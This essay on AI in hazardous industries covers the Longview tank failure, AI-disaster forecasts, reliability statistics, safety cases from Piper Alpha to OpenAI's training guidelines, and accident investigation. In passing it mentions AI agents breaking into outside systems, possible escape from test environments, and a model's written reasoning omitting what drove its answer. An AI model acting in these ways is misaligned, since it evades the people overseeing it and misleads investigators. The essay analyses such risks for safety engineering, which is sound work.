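The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026) describes ten months of warnings. In July 2025 an inspection contractor measured the tank's steel walls from the outside and found that the lower parts had thinned well below the minimum safe thickness. The contractor reported that the tank was not fit for continued service unless repaired. The company had the walls measured again in October and February, with similar results, but did not inspect the inside, repair the walls, lower the permitted liquid level or take the tank out of use.

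At about 4:08 on the morning of the accident, a fault in the digester, where white liquor cooks the wood chips, stopped the flow out of the tank. Liquor kept flowing in, and by 6:22 the tank was about 90 per cent full. It failed at about 7:09, while maintenance workers were in ground-floor workshops around it, waiting for their morning meetings. The tank had no bund, a wall that contains spills. A former engineer told investigators that the mill's previous owner had put the tank in the courtyard because "that was the available area".

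In November the state's labour department fined the company nearly $9.2 million, the largest workplace safety fine in the department's history. FOX 13 Seattle's *Longview, WA paper mill slapped with record $10M fine in fatal spill* reports that the department issued a separate citation for each of the 43 weeks the tank stayed in use after the first warning. The company denies acting wilfully. According to KLOG's *Nippon Appealing State Penalties for May 26th Disaster*, the company plans to appeal and says nobody has yet established the root cause.

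The accident fits the organisational view very closely, though the forensic work on the tank isn't finished. The published findings don't mention AI, and it is hard to see what AI would have added. Managers would have learned little from corrosion software like Yokogawa's, since the mill already had three sets of measurements. A forecast that the walls would last until the next planned shutdown might have given them a reason to wait.

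Longview was one of several serious accidents within a year. The Spokesman-Review's *Longview paper mill implosion* quotes the CSB's chairman as saying that its six most recent investigations covered 36 deaths in 10.5 months, the most it had ever investigated in a comparable period. Two of the deaths were at U.S. Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, in August 2025. A stuck valve cracked and released flammable gas while workers were washing it with high-pressure water. Chemical Processing's *Lessons from the 2025 Clairton Coke Explosion* reports that the company's written procedures specified steam, but workers had been using water for at least three years.

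In several other recent accidents, someone opened the wrong piece of equipment. Chemical Processing's *CSB Issues New Incident Reports, Final Findings on PEMEX, Dow Chemical Releases* describes three of them. At a refinery in Martinez, California, contractors opened a pipe joint on a live system, causing an estimated $924 million in damage. At the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, workers opened a joint near the one they had been sent to open, releasing toxic gas that killed two people. At a chemical plant in Freeport, Texas, a worker took apart a fitting on a live chlorine line that somebody had isolated and tagged incorrectly.

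Software that checked a tag against the work order could prevent some of these accidents. A language model that drafted the isolation list could also cause one. The accident would look just like the one at Freeport, and investigators would learn about the model only if they asked how the list was written. There is no sign that this has happened. But the absence of AI from accident reports is weaker evidence that it played no part in paperwork than that it played no part in controllers, which usually leave a record of what they did.

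### What the forecasts predict

Three forecasts made in 2026 have drawn a lot of attention. In February, the American consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a major economy. The same month, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, told the Guardian that a "Hindenburg moment" was "very plausible" (*Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster*, 2026). In November, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the same newspaper, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (quoted in NDTV, *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*).

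| | Gartner | Hinton | Wooldridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Shutdown of national critical infrastructure in a G20 country | A large power failure, or a week without the financial system | A disaster that destroys confidence in AI |
| Cause | Misconfigured AI | AI, possibly directed by attackers | AI products sold before anyone has tested them properly |
| Deadline | 2028 | End of 2027 | None |
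| Main reason | Small changes to opaque models have unpredictable effects | AI agents have already broken into outside systems | Commercial pressure |
| Probability | None given | None given | "Very plausible" |

Gartner's forecast comes closest to describing an industrial accident, because it concerns mistakes by well-meaning staff, such as a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point. In its example, a model misreads electricity demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. This could happen in principle, and the German solar installations showed that a single badly chosen number can endanger a grid. But Gartner overstates how much grids depend on AI. Operators use AI to forecast demand and wind, while conventional control programs and human dispatchers still do most of the balancing.

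Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at 2028. It also sells advice on this risk, and the announcement promotes a report for clients and a series of security conferences. The forecast could still be right, but the firm benefits from the publicity now and will lose little if nothing has happened by 2028.

The forecast has a date and a place, so people can check it in principle, but they may still disagree about the result because it doesn't specify how long a shutdown must last or how much of the country it must affect. The Amazon case shows that people can also disagree about the cause, attributing the same outage to misconfigured AI or to human error. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal would not have counted even if AI had caused it, because neither country is a full member of the G20. The expert panel took about five months to publish its first factual report on that blackout, so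 people might not know the cause of a December 2028 blackout until well into 2029.

According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, Hinton had in mind an AI-enabled cyberattack on power infrastructure or a week-long financial outage, not a nuclear accident. If criminals used AI to black out a city next year, he would be right, but because the blackout would be an attack, it would reveal little about the risk of accidents. His forecast has the clearest deadline of the three, though he didn't specify how large a power failure would have to be to count.

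According to Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, Hinton compared the Hugging Face break-in to Three Mile Island, which came seven years before Chernobyl. The comparison gives no reason to expect a larger disaster within about 18 months of the smaller one. The two reactors had different designs and failed for different reasons, and the first accident did not make the second more likely. The break-ins themselves are a better argument for Hinton's forecast, because they show that agents can get past some real defences. Even if the forecast comes true, it may not support his reasoning, just as Chernobyl did not support Perrow's.

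Wooldridge's reasoning is mostly about organisations. He blames the pressure on companies to win customers before they fully understand what their products can do and how they might fail (Sample, 2026, *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*). His examples included a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI-powered hack that grounds airlines. He set no deadline, so events could never prove his warning wrong, though a disaster could confirm it.

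He was also predicting a public reaction more than damage. The Hindenburg, a German airship, burned in front of newsreel cameras in 1937, and 36 people died. The crash of the American naval airship Akron four years earlier had killed 73 but affected the public much less. The 36 deaths the CSB counted in 10.5 months also drew far less attention than the Hindenburg's. A modest accident on camera could therefore do more to turn people against AI than a deadlier one at a remote plant.

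Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI* summarises an Axios report from October 2026, in which many insiders at AI companies expected a catastrophic event within six to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI told Axios that it did not treat such scenarios as inevitable. These insiders know the technology well but may not know much about industrial equipment such as substations and relief valves.

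Sceptics have mostly argued from past cyberattacks. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published in October 2025, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out that NotPetya, perhaps the costliest attack ever, did about $10 billion of damage, and that most very large attacks cost hundreds of millions. These figures are a sensible starting point for estimating the damage an attack might do. Another expert in the article thought AI was far from acting without a person to give it a purpose, but the incidents of 2026 have made that view less reassuring.

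### What a clean record is worth

Even if AI has not yet caused a major accident at a plant, too few plants have used it for control to show that it is safe there or that the warnings were exaggerated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 plants have each run a learned controller for two years, and that plants of this kind normally have one major accident per 10,000 years of operation. Together they have 400 plant-years of experience, in which the normal rate would produce an average of 0.04 major accidents.

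| Effect of AI on the accident rate | Accidents expected in 400 plant-years | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 0.02 | 98% |
| No effect | 0.04 | 96% |
| Makes it ten times higher | 0.4 | 67% |

A clean record is the most likely result in all three cases. Ruling out a tenfold increase at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about 3,000 plant-years without an accident, and ruling out a doubling would take about 15,000. An accident would be more informative. The chance of at least one accident in 400 plant-years is about 4 per cent if AI has no effect and 33 per cent if it makes accidents ten times as common. Even then, investigators might find that the plant had a neglected tank like the one at Longview.

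The real number of plant-years is unknown, because no public register shows which plants let AI adjust their valves. Companies also seem to begin with jobs where mistakes do less harm, so a good record on those jobs is weak evidence about the risk of a runaway reaction. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said in the Transformer article that people have never used language models like this before, so there is no database of past failures and "we might feel safer than we are".

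Some of the technology is also too new to have much of a record. The ControlRooms agents date only from September 2026, and the company describes them in Chemical Online as the first system of their kind. The CSB expects to take 12 to 18 months to complete its final report on Longview. If an accident involving such an agent happened in autumn 2026 and the CSB took as long to report on it, the report would not appear until late 2027 at the earliest.

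## Can a safety case show that an AI component is safe enough?

A company deciding whether to install an AI component can't wait for thousands of plant-years of experience with it. Several hazardous industries make such decisions using a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. They became much better known after a disaster in the North Sea.

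### Piper Alpha, 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform with two pumps for condensate, a light, flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. On 6 July 1988 a day crew took the relief valve off one pump for servicing and covered the opening with a metal plate. They had not refitted the valve when their shift ended. That evening the other pump stopped, and the night shift started the pump with the missing valve, not knowing it had been removed. Condensate leaked past the plate and exploded.

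Pipelines to neighbouring platforms then ruptured and fed fires hotter than 700°C. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* reports that 167 people died within two hours and 61 survived, some by jumping 175 feet into the sea.

The Scottish judge William Cullen, who led the public inquiry, blamed the platform's management as well as the leak. In Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, he recalls that the platform had no procedure for shift handovers, and that staff often ignored the written permit system for maintenance work. A government inspector had visited the month before the disaster and found little wrong. The inspector's department was responsible for both oil production and safety, which Energy Voice says some people saw as a conflict of interest.

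Until then, the government had mostly written detailed rules about equipment, and inspectors had checked whether platforms complied. A platform could pass inspection and still have no safe way to hand a half-finished job to the next shift. Cullen wanted each operator to identify its own major hazards and argue, with evidence, that it had them under control. According to HSE, which took over offshore safety from the energy department, the resulting regulations date from November 1992 and were introduced in May 1993.

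Under the U.K. offshore safety regime, an operator had to have a safety case accepted before operations could begin (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). The rules were "goal-setting", meaning that they set the required result and left the operator to choose and defend the method.

This approach suits AI fairly well. Nobody can write a complete list of equipment rules for a learned controller, but a goal such as "no single wrong output may cause a release" applies to any controller. The drawback is that the company writing the safety case has the most to gain from a favourable answer.

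### What a safety case contains

Suppose an AI model advises operators on a distillation column. Every five minutes it recommends a setting for the valve that drains the bottom of the column, and an operator decides whether to enter it. If the drain stays too far closed, the column could overflow, as the tower at Texas City did. A separate high-level trip should stop the feed before that happens. (The column and all its numbers are invented.)

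The main claim should be narrow, such as "In normal running, at 60 to 100 per cent of the design feed rate, version 3 of the model will not cause an overflow more than once in 10,000 years." This leaves out startups, because the model was trained on very few of them.

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the smaller claims and evidence beneath it. A table can hold the same information for a small case:

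| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice is rare | Tests on a year of plant data that the developers never saw | Next year will resemble that year | A new feedstock or a vendor update |
| Operators usually catch it | Drills in which an instructor inserts false advice | Crews behave on a night shift as they do in drills | Logs showing that a crew accepts every recommendation |
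| The trip stops the feed if they don't | Test records and wiring drawings | The trip shares nothing with the model | The model turns out to use the trip's sensor |
| Nobody uses the model outside normal running | Software that hides the advice below 60 per cent feed | The feed meter is accurate | Logs showing advice on screen during a startup |

The last column is the most important to read and the one a hurried company is most likely to leave blank. For each entry, the safety case should name someone to watch for the problem and state what happens if it appears. For instance, if the vendor updates the model, the advice might stay switched off until an engineer has repeated the tests.

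How good the model has to be also depends on the supporting claims. If operators miss one dangerous recommendation in ten and the trip fails one time in 1,000, the plant can tolerate one dangerous recommendation a year, because one will get past both only once in 10,000 years (1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year). If operators accept whatever the model recommends, the limit falls to one dangerous recommendation in ten years. If the trip also fails one time in 100 rather than 1,000, the limit falls to one in 100 years. Spending money on the trip may therefore strengthen the safety case more than spending it on the model.

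### What a clean record can support

Companies often want to use operating experience as evidence that dangerous failures are rare. If such failures happen at random at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n, or about 3/n

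The controller at ENEOS Materials directly operates its column's valves. By 2026 it had run for about four years without a reported problem caused by the model. Under the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of years without a failure, this record supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the controller fails dangerously fewer than about 0.75 times a year, or once in 16 months. The true rate may be far lower, but four years on one column can't show it.

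| Time without a dangerous failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 35 days (the first ENEOS trial) | 31 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 34 years | About one in 11 years, the best that IEC 61511 lets a company assume for an ordinary control system |
| 300 years | One in 100 years |

A rate of 0.75 events a year would be just low enough for the hypothetical column if it had the better trip and operators who stayed alert. With the poorer trip and operators who accept everything, the company would need 300 years without an event to show that the rate was low enough.

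The calculation holds only for the same model in the same conditions. The ENEOS count starts with the version of April 2022, and strictly speaking, any later retraining would reset *n* to zero. Engineers can argue that some of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but they have to justify this. If a model fails only when a hard frost coincides with a fouled heat exchanger, and this happens once in ten years, four years without a failure may not have included those conditions.

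The result also depends on what counts as a failure. If a rule-based limit twice corrected an output that would have been dangerous, the controller failed twice even though the column's record is clean. Two failures in four years raise the upper bound to about 1.6 a year. A company that doesn't log such corrections can't calculate this bound accurately.

Ten similar columns running the same version for four years would lower the bound to 0.075 a year, although they may share a fault that appears only in weather none of them has had. Simulation can produce thousands of years of operation in a weekend, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator.

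The same arithmetic applies to the trip. Engineers would need about 3,000 successful tests to show from tests alone that it fails no more than one time in 1,000, and no single trip will ever undergo that many. They can combine results from many plants because sensors and valves of the same type mostly wear out in familiar ways. AI vendors with many customers will be tempted to combine results too. The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, allows a company to present software as "proven in use". In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list calls the standard's requirements for doing this weak.

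Some researchers propose calculating a level of confidence in a safety case's whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of a technique usually offer one worked example in which the result looks plausible.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

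On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the aircraft's safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000. The safety case was complete, at least on paper, about 18 months before the fire.

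Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. It had identified the risk of fire around the hot pipe but wrongly rated it as improbable. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's explanation that nearly everyone assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a "tick-box" exercise because the people writing it thought they already knew the aircraft was safe. The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because engineers had modified the aircraft during that time, including to let it refuel in the air.

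Haddon-Cave still thought a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government rejected four of his 84 recommendations, including this one, according to UK MAA (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator that Britain set up after the review.

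### Does arguing for safety make people less safe?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) and other papers, Nancy Leveson warns that even careful engineers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard study.

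An engineer who has to show that operators on the invented column catch bad advice may count the drills that went well and find a reason to leave out the tired night crew. The same engineer would start with that crew if the job were to fool the operators.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's findings. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which staff spend so much time writing arguments that they do little to make the system safe.

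Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, of the University of York, reject criticisms that assume companies write the case only when the system is finished, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that one could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth its cost, and say they know of no answer for most such activities. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to replace safety cases with something else, but it gives little reason to think safety cases work.

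The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, in *NYTimes* (2014), a message to the same mailing list, asked why the engineers who approve designs for America's aviation regulator don't show the same bias, if it is such a big problem. Many of those engineers work for the manufacturers. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, suggest that they may be biased after all. Investigators for the US Congress criticised how much of the approval work the regulator had left to Boeing's staff.

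The contributor who called the "proven in use" rules weak reports that companies present much the same case for the same equipment whether or not the regulator requires a safety case, and sees no systematic bias. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that confirmation bias may depend less on the format than on who writes the argument and who checks it.

Some engineers have tried to make arguments against a safety case part of the case itself. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed "eliminative argumentation", in which the people writing the case list reasons to doubt each claim and gain confidence in it only by eliminating those reasons. This makes the table's last column the main part of the work. The method still depends on somebody at the company being willing to write down an embarrassing doubt.

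Cullen, whose inquiry made safety cases compulsory offshore, seems to have seen them in a similar way. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes him from a later rail inquiry as saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk".

### Methods for learned components

A conventional safety case for software relies heavily on requirements and on code that somebody can read. For a learned component, engineers have to make much of the argument from data. In 2021 researchers at York published a method for this called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, and each contributes a part of the argument. For the column adviser they might look like this:

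| AMLAS stage | What the engineers would do |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Find out from the hazard study how the model's advice could contribute to an overflow |
| Safety requirements | Turn this into something measurable, such as a maximum error in the estimated level |
| Data | Show that the training data are accurate and cover cold weather, low feed rates and faulty gauges |
| Learning | Justify the type of model and the way they trained it |
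| Verification | Have people outside the development team test it on data the developers have not seen |
| Deployment | Test it with the real screens and operators, and monitor for conditions outside its range |

The main benefit of AMLAS is that someone has to trace a hazard all the way to the data. If the training set has no examples of a stuck gauge, this gives the engineers a reason to find out before a gauge sticks on the column.

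The verification stage has the same statistical limit as operating experience. If the adviser makes no dangerous error in 3,000 independent test cases, its error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 under the 3/n rule. The adviser makes about 105,000 recommendations a year, so about 105 of them could be dangerous. This is only a rough estimate because successive recommendations are so alike, but a test like this can't establish a rate of "once in a century".

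AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples. For a controller trained by trial and error in a simulator, engineers also have to argue that the simulator resembles the plant, which may well be the hardest part.

In 2025 Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York proposed a broader framework, the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded). It places the argument about the learned component inside an argument about the whole system and its setting. "Balanced" means considering safety together with other ethical questions, such as fairness and privacy. "Integrated" means connecting the social and technical parts so that readers can trace each decision to someone accountable for it. "Grounded" means following established safety practice, including matching effort to risk. The framework also covers general-purpose models, which may behave dangerously in ways that nobody specified.

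A refinery safety case that followed this advice would have to consider staffing, fatigue and where contractors put their trailers, which a case about the model alone would leave out. It would also be longer, and length did not make the Nimrod case sound. Nobody seems to have published evidence that plants using either method have fewer accidents.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have also adopted the term "safety case". Clymer and colleagues proposed an early framework in *Safety Cases* (2024), which lists 16 kinds of argument a developer might use. They rated each on how soon it could be made, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three.

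Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), expected early cases to rely on inability, the argument that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. That argument gets weaker as models improve, so they thought developers would eventually have to argue that a dangerous capability won't be used harmfully.

At a plant, an inability argument can rest on the model's limited access to equipment. A model connected only to a display can't open a valve, however capable it becomes, although it can still persuade an operator to open one.

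Feakins and colleagues, who know the older tradition well, think much of the work on frontier AI uses the term "safety case" without following the practice. They complain that it is mostly an attempt to justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing seriously wrong. In aerospace, they argue, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They also give an example that goes straight from a claim to test results, with no argument connecting them.

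After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed using safety cases earlier, while models are still being developed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November every OpenAI research job involving AI agents had to have a link to an approved safety case, and that a central system could cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds.

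This addresses part of the criticism from York, because the work now starts before the model is finished. It still differs from industrial practice in three ways.

**Defined use.** An offshore case covers one installation, and the column case covers one model on one column. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to training, not to internal or external use of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage from research to public release, but even that can't cover every use customers think of. A refinery that builds an adviser on such a model can't rely on the developer's case, which would mostly cover risks such as escape from a test environment, and wouldn't cover the level in a column.

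In the offshore industry, an independent regulator reads the safety case. OpenAI's reviewers are the head of the research team, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In November OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations, and it says their assessments complement its safety cases. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the head of another research group says that the four organisations have very narrow access and that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

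The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one assessor, Apollo Research. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Unlike QinetiQ in the Nimrod case, Apollo will at least examine evidence. Outside reviewers already found security weaknesses at OpenAI in an earlier pilot. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified the company's fixes.

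A North Sea operator could not operate without an accepted safety case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, each senior reviewer can veto a training run, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI paused training in September and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it will sometimes stop. Still, the reviewers work for OpenAI, which wants the model and can rewrite its own rules. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff.

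OpenAI has been wary of giving an outside body this power. In its June 2026 policy blueprint, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company said the US government's testing centre should not "approve or block deployments". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI proposal would have companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but leaves enforcement undecided.

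Unlike OpenAI, a plant can give the veto to a process safety manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the AI project, whatever powers the plant's regulator has.

### What a plant can claim today

If a model can act in only a few ways, a plant can make a credible case about what happens when it is wrong, without understanding how it works. Engineers can assume that the model recommends or applies the worst possible setting at the worst moment, and show that an overflow would still require the automatic trip to fail too. They can support this with drawings, trip tests and a check that the model and the trip share no sensors. The trip must also act fast enough, so the case is much easier to make for the level in a distillation column than for a runaway polymerisation.

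The plant can also report how accurate the model was on plant data it had not seen before, and how long a particular version has run without a dangerous failure. The running time should be reported with the 3/n upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures. After four years without one, that bound is 0.75 failures a year. This is a poor basis for calling a model "100 per cent reliable", as an employee at Yokkaichi did, or for counting it as a layer of protection, and it is too weak to show that a learned controller is as dependable as an ordinary one. Evidence from another site may help engineers decide what to test, but it can't replace the tests.

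If a language model drafts maintenance procedures, no automatic trip will catch its errors, so the plant can claim only that a qualified person checked each procedure against the equipment and had enough time to do it. If the plant issues 2,000 procedures a year and each check takes half an hour, the checks take 1,000 hours of an engineer's time, and the company's staffing records will show whether it paid for those hours.

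## Will accidents involving AI be investigated and learned from?

When an accident proves a company's safety case wrong, other plants can learn from the mistake only if somebody works out what happened and tells them. For example, in 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed, descended too early and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

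In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's staff remove the names and publish the hazards they find. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is, but one report can be enough to reveal it.

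### What a good investigation needs

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airliner crashes in the United States. It doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises a manufacturer. It can demand records and take wreckage. Manufacturers help establish the facts because they know the equipment best, but the board writes and publishes the conclusions. US law keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses one less reason to stay silent.

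Congress created the CSB in 1990 on the same model, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). Former OSHA official Jordan Barab says in the article that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mainly look for broken rules. The CSB can also examine causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers and postponed maintenance.

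The CSB can require companies to hand over documents, but it can't fine anyone or order a change. It makes recommendations and tracks what happens to them. OSHA and the EPA must reply within 180 days, but they can reject the recommendations. Companies don't have to reply. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* (2026) reports that Yenkin-Majestic, where an explosion killed one employee in 2021, has given no substantive response to five recommendations from 2023. The CSB wrote to the company in December 2023, February 2026 and September 2026. The company had an obvious reason to say little while it faced prosecution. It pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion nine days before the last letter.

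### From the wrong valve to its causes

An investigator could describe the furnace explosion at Shell's Monaca plant in one sentence: an engineer opened the wrong valve. Jens Rasmussen, who described how everyday work drifts towards danger, developed a kind of diagram called an AcciMap to take such explanations further. The investigator puts the physical events near the bottom and asks of each one what caused it or allowed it to happen. The answers go on higher levels, up to the government. A simple version for Monaca, drawn mostly from gHale, might look like this:

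| Level | What contributed |
|---|---|
| Government and standards | The federal rules require a hazard study, but don't insist on engineered protection wherever the study finds a fatal hazard. The industry standard for control screens is voluntary. |
| Company management | Shell knew that gas could flow back and explode, and relied on 11 administrative controls. |
| Planning of the work | Shell gave the job to a control engineer who had limited knowledge of the process and had never done it before. Nobody had set up the licensor's control panel for this step. |
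| Actions and events | The engineer opened the wrong valve, which left both isolation valves open. Gas reached the lit pilot flames. |
| Equipment and surroundings | One screen showed three nearly identical valves and had no confirmation step. Four other furnaces were producing gas. |

The map's top row goes further than the CSB's two main findings, which concern Shell's administrative controls and its screen. The map also raises questions that the short explanation doesn't, such as how much experience the plant as a whole had of the job. It had little, because Shell had not cleaned this part of any furnace since the plant opened in 2022.

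Investigators using Nancy Leveson's method, CAST (causal analysis based on system theory), examine everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the process safe. They ask what each was responsible for, what information it had and why its action seemed right at the time. The Monaca engineer believed that the command would open a different valve, and nothing on the screen showed otherwise. Managers believed that 11 instructions were enough, and may have had no evidence to the contrary until the explosion.

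If an AI agent had sent the command, a hurried investigator could write "AI error" where an earlier one would have written "operator error", and the company could retrain the model and consider the matter closed. But the near-identical tags would still be on the screen, and the furnace would still lack engineered protection against backflow.

CAST is also harder to apply to an AI agent. An investigator can ask an engineer what they thought the valve was, but a language model asked the same question may make up an explanation afterwards. The reasoning it wrote at the time may also mislead, since Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer.

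Both methods depend on judgement. The AcciMap method has no rule for where an investigation should stop, and two teams can draw different maps of the same accident. It also does not rank the causes, so a company that finds 40 may start with the cheapest to fix.

### The Chemical Safety Board's uncertain future

As of late November 2026, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is still operating but has no full-year budget. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026) reports that in January Congress approved $14 million for the year to September. In April the White House asked Congress to close the agency. This was the sixth such request since 2017, according to Safety+Health (2026), and Congress has so far granted none of them.

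A House committee was considering the Chemical Safety Board's next budget when the tank at Longview ruptured in May. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* (2026) reports that a proposal to cut the budget to about $8.2 million was under consideration while the board's investigators were at the site. In June the committee approved $14 million instead, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), but the full Congress has not yet agreed to that amount.

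A temporary law funds federal agencies until 11 December (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe thinks another short extension is most likely (*The Topline*, 2026).

The White House's argument that the CSB duplicates the EPA's work is weak if Barab is right about what the two agencies look for. The saving would also be small, since the CSB's annual budget is about 15 per cent of the damage at Monaca alone.

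The board has problems besides money. In May a member of Congress, quoted in Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*, said that three of its five seats were vacant. It has fewer than 50 staff. However, the Chemical Safety Board's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) says that it has cleared its backlog of old investigations, and it had eight open at the end of that fiscal year. Investigating an accident involving a learned controller would require specialists whom a board this size may not employ, and its budget has been roughly flat since 2023.

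### What AI changes for an investigator

Investigators often test an explanation by recreating the conditions of the accident. This is harder with a language model because its answers to the same question vary. Suppose a maintenance assistant leaves out a vital step in one answer in 200. An investigator who repeats the question 100 times has a 61 per cent chance (0.995^100) of seeing no error, and would need about 600 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

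A learned controller usually gives the same output for the same input, so a replay is more informative if the investigator has the exact input and the same version of the model. An agent is the hardest to replay because its actions depend on everything it has read and on how other systems responded, and those systems will probably have changed since the accident.

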